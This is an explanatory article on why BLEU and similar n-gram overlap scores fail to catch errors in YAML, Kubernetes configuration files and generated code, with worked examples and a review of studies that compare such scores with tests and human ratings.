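# Why BLEU and other n-gram overlap scores miss errors in YAML and other structured code

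## What structured output must get right and how BLEU scores it

BLEU (bilingual evaluation understudy) is a score for machine translation. It measures how many short runs of words a translation shares with one that a human translator wrote. Researchers later applied it to program code, and then to the configuration files, automation scripts and database queries that language models write. BLEU compares wording, but the quality of a configuration file depends on what happens when a machine reads it, so one missing letter can take a service offline and barely change the score.

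### Text that a program has to read

Structured output is text in a format with a fixed grammar, which a program turns into data or actions. JSON is a common format for passing data between programs. YAML does much the same job but is easier for people to read, and many tools use it for their settings. Terraform sets up cloud servers, networks and storage from files that describe them, and SQL is a language for querying databases.

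People correct a misspelt word as they read, often without noticing. Most programs don't correct their input, so small details matter, such as the exact name of a field or whether a value is a number or text. In its usual style, YAML also relies on indentation to mark structure, whereas JSON, Terraform and SQL use brackets, braces and keywords, and are indented only for human readers.

According to the format's specification, the YAML Language Development Team's *YAML Ain’t Markup Language (YAML™) version 1.2* (2021), three building blocks are enough for any data structure. A mapping pairs keys with values, a sequence is a list, and a scalar is a single value such as a word or a number. All three appear in this fragment of a settings file for Kubernetes, a system that runs packaged programs, called containers, across a group of machines called a cluster:

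```yaml
spec:
  replicas: 3
  template:
    spec:
      containers:
        - name: web
          image: nginx:1.27
```

The value of `replicas` is the scalar 3. The value of `containers` is a list, and the dash opens its only item, a mapping with the keys `name` and `image`. Given the complete file, Kubernetes would keep three copies of one container running, each with version 1.27 of the web server nginx.

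In YAML, a nested entry must be indented further than its parent, and entries at the same level must start in the same column. Indentation cannot use tabs, but using two spaces or four per level makes no difference. The way a value is written determines its type. Under the specification's recommended default rules, an unquoted 3 is an integer, a quoted 3 is text, and an unquoted `true` is a boolean.

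Two YAML files can look quite different and hold identical data. The keys of a mapping have no order, so `image` could come before `name`. Comments are not part of the data, and a writer may replace the indented mapping with one in curly braces on a single line. However, a difference of only a few spaces can change the data.

### Parsing, schema and intent

If a user asks for three copies of the web server, the file must parse, fit the schema, and do what the user wanted. Each requirement makes sense only if the file meets the one before it.

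Parse validity means that a program can read the text as its intended format. Moving the `image` line one column to the left makes the fragment invalid, because the line is then too far left to belong with `name` and too far right to start a new list item. A YAML parser stops there with an error, and nothing runs. Moving the line four columns to the left instead aligns it with `containers`. The file then parses, but `image` belongs to a different mapping, where Kubernetes has no such field.

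That second slip breaks the schema, the machine-readable rules on which fields a tool accepts, where they go and what types they take. (The YAML specification also uses the word "schema", but for its rules on guessing types.) The simplest schema error is a misspelt field, such as `replica: 3` for `replicas: 3`, which is still valid YAML. Kubernetes (2023) used the same typo in a post on version 1.27 to explain why validation exists. Before version 1.8, the system ignored the unknown field and the number of copies fell back to one, which could cause an outage.

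According to Kubernetes' *API Overview*, a value of the wrong type or a missing required field is always an error, but the handling of an unknown field depends on the validation mode. By default, the server drops the field, carries out the rest of the request and returns a warning. In strict mode, which is the default in kubectl, the usual command-line tool, it rejects the whole request. The share of "valid" files in an evaluation therefore depends on how strictly the files were checked, even when this isn't stated.

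Schemas also cannot check every rule, even with stricter settings. *KEP-4153*, a Kubernetes design proposal, sets a goal of replacing at least 95% of the project's hand-written validation code with declared rules. The remainder would mostly be rules that depend on the server's current state, so nobody can check them from the file alone.

A semantic error passes all of these checks. If the user asked for three copies and the file reads `replicas: 2`, the file parses, every field is legal, and the cluster accepts it and runs two copies. Kubernetes' *KEP-2885*, which proposed the server's check for unknown fields, explicitly leaves complete "business-logic" validation out of its goals. A Kubernetes dry run, which takes a request through the server's normal stages without storing the result, would also accept either number. The mistake shows only when the file is compared with the request, so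 to catch it, someone has to write down what the user wanted in a form that a program can test.

### How BLEU arrives at a number

Kishore Papineni, Salim Roukos, Todd Ward and Wei-Jing Zhu introduced BLEU in 2002, in *BLEU: a Method for Automatic Evaluation of Machine Translation*. They wanted a substitute for human judges when comparing translation systems, and they checked the scores against human ratings. They designed BLEU to measure a system's average quality over a corpus (a large collection of test sentences), and relied on errors in scoring individual sentences to average out.

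The calculation is simple enough to do by hand. For example, the reference answer could be "the backup job runs every night at two" and the output "the backup job runs every morning at two".

BLEU first splits both texts into tokens, which in prose are words and punctuation marks. The splitting rules affect the score. Post (2018), in *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, scored the output of one translation system under several common schemes and found gaps of up to 1.8 points on the usual scale of 0 to 100, larger than many of the improvements that papers report. Many tokenisers also discard indentation, which is a further problem for YAML.

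BLEU then compares n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens, for n from one to four. The output has eight single tokens, seven pairs, six runs of three and five runs of four. For each length, the precision pₙ is the share of the output's runs that also occur in the reference. The four precisions are 7/8, 5/7, 3/6 and 2/5, because every run that contains the one wrong word fails to match.

These counts need two corrections. The first is for repetition. An output of "the" repeated eight times would have a perfect p₁, since "the" occurs once in the reference. BLEU therefore clips the count, so that a run is counted at most as many times as it appears in the reference, and p₁ drops to 1/8. The second correction is for length. The output "the backup job runs" has a precision of 1 for runs of every length, because all of it is in the reference, but half the sentence is missing. The brevity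 penalty BP lowers the score of outputs that are too short. If c is the length of the output and r that of the reference, BP is 1 when c is greater than r and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise. An output of four tokens against a reference of eight has a BP of e^(−1), or 0.37.

The full formula, with the sum running over n from 1 to 4, is

BLEU = BP · exp(¼ Σ log pₙ)

The exponential of an average of logarithms is a geometric mean, so without the penalty BLEU is the fourth root of the product of the four precisions. In the example, the product is 1/8 and the lengths are equal, so no penalty applies and the score is 0.59, which many papers would print as 59. If the output had kept "night" and ended in "three" instead of "two", the score would have been 0.84, because only one run of each length includes the last word. The backup runs at the wrong time in both cases, and the scores differ only because the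 mistakes fall at different places in the sentence.

### Single sentences and whole corpora

Because BLEU multiplies its n-gram precisions, a single zero makes the whole score zero. Suppose a second output reads "the backup task runs every morning at two". Six of its eight words are in the reference, but no run of three or four words is, so two of the precisions are zero and the output scores zero.

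| Run length | "the backup job runs every morning at two" | "the backup task runs every morning at two" | Both, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/8 | 6/8 | 13/16 |
| 2 | 5/7 | 3/7 | 8/14 |
| 3 | 3/6 | 0/6 | 3/12 |
| 4 | 2/5 | 0/5 | 2/10 |
| BLEU | 0.59 | 0 | 0.39 |

The last column is corpus-level BLEU, which adds up the matches and totals over all outputs, then applies the formula once. It is not the average of the sentence scores, which would be 0.30. Across thousands of sentences, some run of four tokens nearly always matches, and Post notes that zero counts are rare at the corpus level. According to the tutorial *Computing and reporting BLEU scores* (2020), BLEU "is really only defined at the corpus level".

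To score a single sentence, people use smoothing, which replaces the zero with a small positive number. The documentation of NLTK, a Python library for language processing, lists several methods. One adds 1 to both the matches and the total, which raises the second output's score from 0 to 0.31. Another counts the first n-gram length with no matches as half a match and the next as a quarter, which gives 0.19. A third adds a tiny constant, so the score depends on the constant chosen. Because the same sentence can score 0, 0.19 or 0.31, a sentence-level BLEU score means little unless the smoothing method is stated.

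Chen and Cherry (2014) compared seven smoothing techniques in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*. They attribute BLEU's often poor agreement with human judges on single sentences to its use of a geometric mean. Song, Cohn and Specia (2013) give a similar explanation, that with one sentence and one reference, zero or very low counts for longer n-grams have an outsized effect on the score. A configuration file is longer than a sentence, so an outright zero is less likely. But the person about to apply it needs to know whether that one file is correct, and there is usually only one reference to compare it with.

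BLEU scores also depend on the number of references. Post scored one English-to-Finnish system at 22.04 against one reference and 25.25 against two, with no change to the translations. A good part of the score therefore reflects which of several acceptable wordings the first translator chose. Similarly, a YAML file's score depends partly on whether the reference's author put `image` before `name`, though either order is acceptable.

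### Related scores, and the move to code

Three relatives of BLEU often appear beside it:

- ROUGE-L, which Lin, in *ROUGE*, proposed for judging summaries, finds the longest sequence of tokens that both texts contain in the same order, gaps allowed, and combines its share of the reference with its share of the output.
- chrF counts runs of characters instead of tokens, so a nearly right word still earns part of the credit.
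- Exact match is the share of outputs that are identical to their references.

ROUGE-L scores the first backup sentence 0.88, compared with 0.59 for BLEU, because seven of its eight words are in the right order. But it is no more reliable as a measure of meaning. In one of Lin's examples, "the gunman kill police" scores 0.5 against the reference "police killed the gunman".

Code generation researchers adopted BLEU along with the machine translation models it was designed to evaluate. *Neural Machine Translation for Code Generation* (KC and Morrison, 2023) surveys this work, which treats a description as the source language and a program as the target. The survey lists BLEU and exact match among the field's measures. KC and Morrison note that BLEU cannot measure whether a program works, and that two programs that behave identically may share few n-grams because they use different names. Other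 researchers have since adapted the score to code.

BLEU is widely used in large part because it is cheap. Papineni (2002) described references as a one-time expense shared across all later evaluations, after which scoring another system takes seconds and costs almost nothing. BLEU also works on any language that can be split into tokens, and it doesn't require running the output. This matters more for code than for prose, since KC and Morrison advise running generated programs in an isolated environment in case they are malicious. Proper testing also requires a cluster for a Kubernetes file, sometimes a cloud account for a Terraform file, and a database with the right tables for a query, whereas BLEU needs only one correct answer to compare against.

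## One Kubernetes file and four variants, scored by hand

The example file defines a Pod, the unit of one or more containers that Kubernetes runs together on one machine. This Pod has a single container running the nginx web server.

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: web
spec:
  containers:
    - name: web
      image: nginx:1.27
      securityContext:
        allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
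```

The last line turns off `allowPrivilegeEscalation`, which controls whether a process can gain more privileges than the process that started it, according to Kubernetes' *Configure a Security Context for a Pod or Container*.

Splitting the file on whitespace gives 17 tokens:

```
apiVersion: | v1 | kind: | Pod | metadata: | name: | web | spec: |
containers: | - | name: | web | image: | nginx:1.27 |
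securityContext: | allowPrivilegeEscalation: | false
```

The file contains 17 tokens, which form 16 pairs, 15 runs of three and 14 runs of four. The pair `name: web` occurs twice, so BLEU's clipping counts at most two copies of it in an output as matches.

### Four outputs and their scores

Suppose this file is the reference, and four models each return a slightly different one.

- In the misplaced setting, the last two lines sit four spaces further left, so `securityContext` belongs to the whole Pod and not to the container.
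- In the flipped value, `false` has become `true`.
- In the wrong API version, `v1` has become `apps/v1`.
- In the reordered file, the top-level keys come in the order `spec`, `metadata`, `kind`, `apiVersion`, and everything under them is the same.

The misplaced setting ends like this:

```yaml
spec:
  containers:
    - name: web
      image: nginx:1.27
  securityContext:
    allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
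```

And this is the whole of the reordered file:

```yaml
spec:
  containers:
    - name: web
      image: nginx:1.27
      securityContext:
        allowPrivilegeEscalation: false
metadata:
  name: web
kind: Pod
apiVersion: v1
```

All four outputs have 17 tokens, like the reference, so no brevity penalty applies.

| Output | Single tokens | Pairs | Runs of three | Runs of four | BLEU | Correct? |
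|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced setting | 17/17 | 16/16 | 15/15 | 14/14 | 1.00 | No |
| Flipped value | 16/17 | 15/16 | 14/15 | 13/14 | 0.935 | No |
| Wrong API version | 16/17 | 14/16 | 13/15 | 12/14 | 0.884 | No |
| Reordered file | 17/17 | 13/16 | 9/15 | 7/14 | 0.703 | Yes |

The variant with the misplaced setting differs from the reference only in spaces, which the tokeniser discards. With the flipped value, only the last token is wrong, so the error affects one run of each length. The product of the match fractions simplifies to 13/17, and its fourth root is 0.935. With the wrong API version, the second token is wrong, so the error affects one single token and two runs of each greater length.

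The reordered file contains every token of the reference and loses only the token sequences that cross from one top-level block into the next, such as `false metadata:`. The three joins between blocks break three of the 16 token pairs but half of the four-token sequences, so the reordered file gets the lowest score even though it is the only correct output. A cutoff of 0.8 would reject it and accept the three wrong files.

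### How Kubernetes treats each file

Kubernetes has one `securityContext` block for Pods and another for containers, and their fields differ. The API reference lists `allowPrivilegeEscalation` only for containers, so at the Pod level it is an unknown field. If a file sets it there, kubectl's strict mode rejects the file. The server's default mode, Warn, creates the Pod without the setting and returns a warning, while Ignore mode drops the field without a warning. Kubernetes notes that controllers, the programs that create and update objects automatically, use Warn by default.

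When the server drops the field, the container uses the default value, which is `true` according to Tenable's security checklist rule *5.2.6 Minimize the admission of containers with allowPrivilegeEscalation*. The cluster then runs the same container as it would with the flipped value. So the file with a perfect BLEU score either doesn't run or runs without the protection the user wanted.

The practical damage may be small. The blog post *Stop worrying about ‘allowPrivilegeEscalation’* calls the setting an extra layer of hardening and argues that leaving it on by itself will not get anyone hacked. But the same mistake can misplace any container-only field, including `readOnlyRootFilesystem`, which stops a container from writing to its own root file system.

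The same slip is sometimes harmless. The field `runAsUser`, which sets the user account for a container's processes, exists at both levels, and a value at the Pod level applies to every container in the Pod. If the example had contained `runAsUser: 1000` instead of the privilege setting, moving it four spaces to the left would have made no practical difference, because the Pod has only one container. BLEU is 1.00 in both cases, so telling them apart requires the schema.

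The variant with the wrong API version fails earlier. KubeDojo's online course explains in *Module 3.5* that `apiVersion` and `kind` together select the schema for the rest of the file. Pods belong to the core group, written `v1` with no group name. Kubernetes' *Apps* reference page lists five kinds in the `apps` group: ControllerRevision, DaemonSet, Deployment, ReplicaSet and StatefulSet. Pod isn't one of them, so there is no schema to check the fields against, and lenient validation doesn't help.

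This mistake is easy to make because a Deployment, the usual way to run several copies of a Pod, does belong to `apps`. In *Service*, a thread on the Kubernetes discussion forum, a user who had created a Deployment under `apps/v1` also put `apps/v1` in the file for a Service, which gives a set of Pods a common network address. kubectl returned the error `no matches for kind "Service" in version "apps/v1"`. After the user changed the version to `v1`, the server still rejected the file because it had an extra level, `matchLabels:`, where a Service expects plain text.

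The first attempt has precisions of 20/22, 17/21, 15/20 and 13/19 against the version that other users suggested, for a BLEU of 0.784. The second attempt scores 0.873. These scores leave out the line of dashes at the top of the file. Kubernetes rejected both attempts, but both score higher than the reordered Pod file, which would have worked.

Even the case of a letter matters. In *YAML file issue*, a forum user called nems wrote `V1` instead of `v1` in a short Pod file and got the same kind of error. That mistake would lower BLEU to 0.856 on the 14-token file. Some evaluators convert text to lower case before scoring, in which case the mistake would not lower the score.

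The flipped value passes every one of these checks, since `true` is a legal value in the right place. It is a semantic error.

Kubernetes treats the reordered file exactly like the reference. *KubeBench* (Robinson, Weiss and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 810 Kubernetes YAML writing tasks, rejects BLEU and edit distance because both give lower scores to files that differ from the reference only in key order. It instead checks whether a live cluster accepts the file and whether the declared resources then exist, and it uses a language model to judge the reasoning behind each answer. The two cluster checks would pass the reordered Pod file and fail the one with the wrong API version. They would also pass the file with the flipped value, because the cluster accepts it and the Pod exists.

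### Why one wrong token costs so little

Suppose a file has N tokens and one of them is wrong, at least three places from either end. The wrong token then belongs to one single token, two pairs, three runs of three and four runs of four. Since the file has N − n + 1 runs of length n, the precision for that length is

pₙ = 1 − n/(N − n + 1)

When N is much larger than 4, the logarithm of pₙ is close to −n/N. BLEU averages the four logarithms, and the average of 1, 2, 3 and 4 is 2.5, so

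BLEU ≈ e^(−2.5/N) ≈ 1 − 2.5/N

The exact value is also easy to calculate because the product of the four precisions simplifies to (N − 5)(N − 7) / (N(N − 2)).

| Tokens in the file | Exact BLEU with one interior error | Estimate, 1 − 2.5/N |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 0.828 | 0.853 |
| 50 | 0.948 | 0.950 |
| 100 | 0.974 | 0.975 |
| 400 | 0.994 | 0.994 |

An error lowers the score less as the file grows, although one fatal error makes a long file as useless as a short one. In a 400-token file, a fatal error lowers the score by about half a point on the usual 0-to-100 scale.

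The formula does not depend on what the wrong token is. Putting quotation marks around `nginx:1.27` in the example does not change the data, since the value is text either way, but it changes an interior token, so BLEU falls to 0.828. That is lower than the scores for `apps/v1`, which stops the file from working, and `true`, which removes the protection. Those two errors lower the score less only because they are near the ends of the file.

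### Averages and all-or-nothing files

BLEU averages over short pieces of text, but a file has to be right as a whole to work. Suppose a model gets each token right with probability 0.99, independently, and any wrong token breaks the file. A run of n tokens is then fully right with probability 0.99ⁿ. BLEU takes the geometric mean of these probabilities for n from one to four, which is 0.99^2.5, so its score over a large set of outputs is about 0.975, whatever the length of the files. A file of 100 tokens is fully right with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%.

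| Chance that a token is right | BLEU | 100-token files fully right | 500-token files fully right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.951 | 13% | 0.004% |
| 0.99 | 0.975 | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 90% | 61% |

The last two rows differ by only about two BLEU points, not much more than a change of tokeniser can cause, but most 100-token files fail in one row and nine out of ten work in the other.

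The same problem appears in single files. If each token has a 0.99 chance of being correct, about 37% of 100-token files contain no errors, and another 37% contain exactly one, which is enough to break the file. A file with one error scores about 0.974, or slightly more if the error is near the start or end, while a file with none scores 1.

This model simplifies in several ways:

- Real errors cluster. A model that picks the wrong resource type will get the next few fields wrong as well. For the same number of wrong tokens, clustering leaves more files untouched, so more than 37% would be fully right. It also raises BLEU, because four wrong tokens in a row break seven runs of four, while four scattered ones break sixteen.
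- Many differences from the reference are harmless, such as a Pod called `site` where the reference has `web`. This also makes the true share of working files higher.
- Errors in indentation are not wrong tokens at all under a tokeniser that discards whitespace, which makes the true share lower.
- Each wrong token replaces exactly one right token and matches nothing elsewhere in the reference. Missing and extra lines would change the totals and could bring in the brevity penalty.

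None of these affects the basic difference. BLEU depends on the share of correct tokens, while the chance that a file works falls steeply with its length.

### Values that change type

Quotation marks were harmless around `nginx:1.27`, but in other places they determine whether a value is text or a number. An environment variable, a named setting that a container's program can read, must be text in Kubernetes:

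```yaml
env:
  - name: APP_VERSION
    value: "1.20"
```

Without the quotation marks, 1.20 is a number, so Kubernetes rejects the file in every validation mode. A less strict program may accept the number and convert it back to text, but this can produce `1.2`, a different release, because 1.20 and 1.2 are the same number. Version 1.27 would convert back unchanged, so the mistake can go unnoticed until someone needs a version that ends in zero.

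Removing these quotation marks is fatal and adding them to `nginx:1.27` is harmless, but under whitespace splitting each edit changes one token. Both lower the score by the same amount if they occur at the same position in files of the same length. If the tokeniser discards quotation marks, neither edit changes the score.

The field `defaultMode` sets the permissions of the files that Kubernetes creates from a stored secret, such as a password. It takes either an octal number (base eight) from 0000 to 0777 or a decimal one from 0 to 511. The reference value, octal `0400`, lets only the file's owner read it. If a model leaves out the leading zero, the server still accepts the value, because decimal 400 is within the permitted range. But decimal 400 is 0620 in octal, which lets the owner read and write the file and the owner's group write to it. A model that writes 256 sets the correct permission,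 since that is 0400 in octal. Both versions differ from the reference by one token, and BLEU gives them the same score.

The YAML version also affects how a parser reads a file. In version 1.1, `yes` and `on` can mean true, and `no` and `off` can mean false. The recommended rules of version 1.2 accept only `true` and `false`, but many parsers still follow the older rules, including PyYAML, a common Python library. In workflow files for GitHub Actions, a service that builds and tests software automatically, the top-level key `on` lists the events that start a run. PyYAML turns that key into the boolean true, so a check that loads the file with PyYAML and looks for a key named `on` reports it missing, even though GitHub accepts the file.

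In that case the check is wrong and the output is fine. The opposite can happen with octal numbers, because YAML 1.2's recommended rules treat `0400` as the decimal number 400. An evaluator therefore needs to parse a file by the same rules as the tool that will use it. The BLEU score is the same under either set of rules, because BLEU compares the text before a parser assigns types.

### Repairing the score

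A tokeniser could preserve indentation by starting each line with an extra token that records the number of leading spaces, which gives the example 27 tokens. The variant with the misplaced setting then has two wrong tokens and scores 0.839 instead of 1.00.

But this also lowers the score of correct files that are indented differently. Suppose a model returns the correct file with four spaces per level instead of two, and the container's fields lined up under `name`. The data is identical, but most of the new tokens differ, and the score is 0.451.

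Recording the nesting level instead of the number of spaces solves that. The file with wider indentation returns to 1.00, and the file with the misplaced setting stays at 0.839. The reordered file rises to 0.870, partly because every top-level line now begins with the same token, so some runs of tokens match across the points where reordered sections meet. But it still scores lower than the files with the flipped value (0.961) and the wrong API version (0.910). The tokeniser also has to do part of a YAML parser's job to work out the nesting level.

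Several references would help with harmless variation. The reordered file, for example, scores 1.00 if the evaluator adds it as a second reference. But covering every key order in this example takes 144 references, because the four top-level keys can come in 24 orders and the container's three keys in six. A container with eight fields has 40,320 orders on its own. Each harmless choice of quotation marks multiplies the number again.

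Adding references also cannot lower the score of a wrong file, because BLEU counts a run as a match if it appears in any of them. The file with the misplaced setting still scores 1.00. An output could take its container port from one reference and its health check port from another. Both numbers would match, but the health check would call the wrong port.

Longer n-grams are meant to make the score more sensitive to structure. With runs of up to eight tokens, an interior error lowers the score by about 4.5/N instead of 2.5/N, so a file of 100 tokens still scores above 0.95. The longer runs cross the joins in the reordered file more often, and its score falls from 0.703 to 0.517. Counting only single tokens would give 1.00 to the reordered file and to any random shuffle of the same 17 tokens.

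| Output | Standard BLEU | With nesting levels | With the reordered file as second reference | With runs of up to eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misplaced setting | 1.00 | 0.839 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Flipped value | 0.935 | 0.961 | 0.935 | 0.924 |
| Wrong API version | 0.884 | 0.910 | 0.884 | 0.854 |
| Reordered file (correct) | 0.703 | 0.870 | 1.00 | 0.517 |

Adding both nesting levels and a full set of references would give the correct file the top score, 1.00. The file with the flipped value would still score 0.961, and a longer file with the same error would score closer to 1. The only safe cut-off would be exactly 1, and BLEU would then only test whether the output is identical to one of the references. Parsing both files and comparing the data is simpler.

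## Program code: similarity scores compared with tests and human ratings

Four variants of one file are a small sample, but researchers have made the same comparison with thousands of outputs. They started with ordinary programs because testing a short function doesn't require a cluster or cloud account.

### Correct and wrong programs with overlapping scores

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a language model that OpenAI had trained further on Python code from GitHub. To test it, the team wrote HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. Each problem has the first line of a function, a description of what the function should do, a reference solution, and unit tests (7.7 on average) that run the function on chosen inputs and check the results. The team wrote the problems by hand because Codex had been trained on code from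 GitHub, which already holds solutions to many published exercises.

An output is correct if it passes every test for its problem. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100 attempts per problem.

Chen and colleagues also calculated BLEU for every HumanEval output of the 12-billion-parameter Codex model. For four randomly chosen problems, they plotted the score distributions of the correct and wrong outputs. The distributions overlapped so much that no cutoff would separate the two groups cleanly, and wrong programs often scored higher than correct ones.

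This is a fair test of BLEU. All the outputs in a plot answer the same problem and are compared with the same reference, so easy problems cannot inflate the scores of correct programs. The "wrong" label is also reliable, since a program that fails a test behaves differently from the reference. A program that passes may still have a fault that the tests miss. But the published evidence is four plots, with no number for how much BLEU helps on average. *VerilogEval* (2023) repeats the plot for two problems in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips, and the curves overlap there too.

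### Single outputs and whole models

*Out of the BLEU* (Evtikhiev et al., 2022) used human ratings instead of tests. Its main dataset was CoNaLa, a collection of programming questions from Stack Overflow with mostly one-line Python answers. Five models answered 472 questions, and programmers rated each answer from 0 (irrelevant) to 4 (solves the problem) without knowing where it came from. The table shows the ratings converted to a scale of 0 to 100. TranX is an older neural network for generating code.

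| Model | BLEU | chrF | Human rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoNaLa baseline | 12.4 | 17.5 | 8.7 |
| TranX | 28.6 | 28.3 | 26.7 |
| TranX, more training data | 31.5 | 31.1 | 35.2 |
| TranX, more data and reranking | 33.1 | 32.7 | 40.1 |
| Codex | 33.0 | 42.8 | 59.9 |

Codex ties with the best version of TranX on BLEU, but the programmers rated it 20 points higher. One likely reason is that the TranX models had trained on CoNaLa's answers, while Codex saw only three examples. A model that has learned the style of the reference answers matches more of their n-grams, whether or not its own answers are better.

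Five models give only ten pairs to compare, so Evtikhiev and colleagues built about 80 artificial models by swapping 1% to 30% of a model's answers for better or worse ones. BLEU scores conflicted with the human ratings on about 18% of the resulting pairs, and chrF scores on about 8.5%. Even when the BLEU gap was statistically significant and between five and ten points, it conflicted with the ratings 12% of the time. When the BLEU gap was not significant, the raters usually did see a difference. The artificial models are all mixtures of the same five, so these percentages rest on less independent evidence than the number of pairs suggests. Still, it is sensible not to call one model better on this dataset because of a gap of less than five points.

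Their other dataset is closer to configuration files. It consists of Python classes that describe cards from the game Hearthstone, and nearly all follow the same outline. BLEU disagreed with the raters on 45% of pairs there, although the two underlying models were also close in quality, which makes ranking harder.

Evtikhiev and colleagues also explain why an average BLEU score can mislead. One CoNaLa question asks for code that joins the strings `'a'`, `'b'` and `'c'`. The baseline answered `set(['a','b','b'])`, which joins nothing and has a wrong letter, yet it scored 48. Suppose that every answer from model A is about this good and scores 50, while half of model B's answers are perfect and the other half score 0. Both models have a BLEU of 50, but model B solves half the problems and model A none.

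Item-level agreement is how well a score separates right from wrong among individual outputs. Model-level agreement is how well a score ranks models in the same order as tests do. In this example, BLEU's item-level agreement is perfect, since every right answer scores 100 and every wrong one scores 50 or less, but BLEU cannot tell the two models apart.

In practice, BLEU usually ranks models in much the same order as tests do. In *On the Limitations of Embedding Based Methods for Measuring Functional Correctness*, Naik (2024) ran ten models on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems with tests. BLEU put 44 of the 45 pairs of models in the same order as the tests did on HumanEval, and 39 of 45 on MBPP. Over hundreds of problems, chance differences in wording partly cancel out, and a model that writes working code also tends to write code that resembles the reference solution.

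Some of these pairs are easy, because two of the models pass less than 3% of the problems on either benchmark. Without those two, the MBPP figure is 23 of 28. The mistakes can also be large. CodeQwen has the highest BLEU on MBPP but passes 62% of the problems, while GPT-4 passes 80%.

### Scores adapted to code

Attempts to improve BLEU for code began before Codex. Ren, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *CodeBLEU*, proposed a weighted sum of four parts:

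CodeBLEU = α · BLEU + β · BLEU_weight + γ · Match_ast + δ · Match_df

BLEU_weight compares only single tokens and gives the language's reserved words, such as `return`, five times the weight of other tokens. Match_ast compares syntax trees, which show how the parts of a program nest. It is the share of the reference's subtrees that also occur in the output, after dropping the leaves, which contain the names. Match_df compares data flow, meaning which variable gets its value from which. It renames the variables by order of appearance, so using different names doesn't lower the score.

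Ren and colleagues use a function that should return the mean of a list to show why comparing data flow helps. The output wrongly returns `x` instead of `y`, but its BLEU score is 95.47 and its syntax tree matches the reference completely. Only the data flow differs. In another example, the output lacks a closing brace and uses a variable before declaring it. CodeBLEU rightly scores it lower than BLEU does, at 69.73 compared with 75.43, but that is still high for a program that will not compile.

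CodeBLEU was checked against ratings from ten programmers, who scored the outputs of three or four systems on each of three tasks, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). On writing Java functions from descriptions, the correlation with the ratings was 0.977 for CodeBLEU and 0.967 for BLEU, where 1 is perfect. These correlations compare system averages, and there were only four systems. On bug fixing, the three systems had BLEU scores of 90 to 93 but average ratings of only 1.4 to 2.0. A bug fix changes a few tokens, so a model can copy the faulty function and score above 90. BLEU has the same problem when a model has to change one setting in a long YAML file.

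Eghbali and Pradel (2022) point out in *CrystalBLEU* that unrelated programs in the same language share many n-grams because of the language's syntax and conventions. Their code counts all n-grams of one to four tokens in a large sample of programs and ignores the 500 most common. They report that CrystalBLEU distinguishes similar from dissimilar programs 1.9 to 4.5 times as well as BLEU and an earlier variant of BLEU for code.

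That result depends on the measure used, which divides the average score of equivalent pairs of programs by that of non-equivalent pairs. Naik, citing earlier work, notes that raising every score to a power can increase this ratio. If every equivalent pair scores 0.8 and every non-equivalent pair scores 0.4, the ratio is 2. Squaring the scores makes it 4 without changing the order of any two outputs.

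*CodeBERTScore* (Zhou, Alon and colleagues, 2023) does not need tokens to match exactly. It feeds the request and the code into a neural network that turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects the token's meaning in context. It then compares every output token with every reference token, takes the best match for each, and averages the scores. In one of the paper's examples, the reference finds the position of an item in a list. BLEU and CrystalBLEU give a higher score to a program that only reports whether the item is there than to one that finds its position with a different loop, while CodeBERTScore correctly ranks the second program higher.

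### How well these scores agree with tests

Zhou and colleagues compared the scores with test results on Codex outputs for HumanEval problems in Java, C++, Python and JavaScript. Zhuo (2023), in *ICE-Score*, used a sample of outputs from the same Codex version to evaluate a different method, in which GPT-3.5 reads the problem and rates the program from 0 to 4. Both report Kendall's τ, which is 1 if a score orders every pair of outputs as the tests do, 0 if it does no better than chance, and −1 if it reverses every pair. The table shows τ averaged over the four languages. METEOR is a translation score that mainly matches single words.

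| Score | Zhou and colleagues, within each problem | Zhuo, within each problem | Zhuo, all problems pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 0.309 | 0.225 | 0.248 |
| CodeBLEU | 0.325 | 0.253 | 0.281 |
| CrystalBLEU | 0.257 | – | – |
| METEOR | 0.400 | 0.251 | 0.309 |
| CodeBERTScore | 0.405 | 0.243 | 0.275 |
| ICE-Score | – | 0.336 | 0.313 |

The numbers can be compared within a column but not across columns. Zhou and colleagues define τ over pairs without ties. Zhuo used a standard software library whose default version counts ties in the denominator. Outputs that can only pass or fail tie very often, so Zhuo's values are lower. The pooled figures that Zhuo calls "corpus-level" describe single outputs, not the ranking of models.

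By Zhou and colleagues' definition, a τ of 0.309 means that BLEU scores the working program higher in about 65% of pairs where only one program works. The figure is about 70% for CodeBERTScore and would be 50% for guessing. For C++, BLEU's τ is 0.112, which corresponds to 56%. The adaptations to code add little. CrystalBLEU does worse than BLEU on this test, METEOR does about as well as CodeBERTScore, and CodeBLEU is slightly ahead of CodeBERTScore in Zhuo's data.

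Naik then tested CodeBERTScore on the outputs of the ten newer models. Its correlation with passing the tests was 0.16, so it accounts for less than 3% of the variation in whether an output passes. A plain count of character edits did slightly better, at 0.19. CodeBERTScore's values are also hard to interpret on their own. Zhou and colleagues found that randomly chosen, unrelated Java programs have an average similarity of 0.78 before rescaling. On HumanEval, a CodeLlama model that solved 2% of the problems averaged 0.71, while StarChat2, which solved 37%, averaged 0.50.

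*MATCH* (2025) proposes another learned score and compares it with CodeBERTScore and ICE-Score, but it uses outputs from the same old Codex version that Zhou and colleagues used. The comparison therefore gives little evidence of whether the scores can separate good outputs from bad ones in current models.

Huang, Mahmud and colleagues (2026), in *CONCUR*, tested 23 models on 115 problems in concurrent Java, where several threads of a program run at once. They compiled each generated program, then ran a tool that tries different orders in which the threads can take turns, up to a limit. They concluded that CodeBLEU does not reliably reflect whether such programs are correct. Their own check can also miss errors, because it looks for faults such as deadlocks and crashes, and a program without these can still do the wrong thing.

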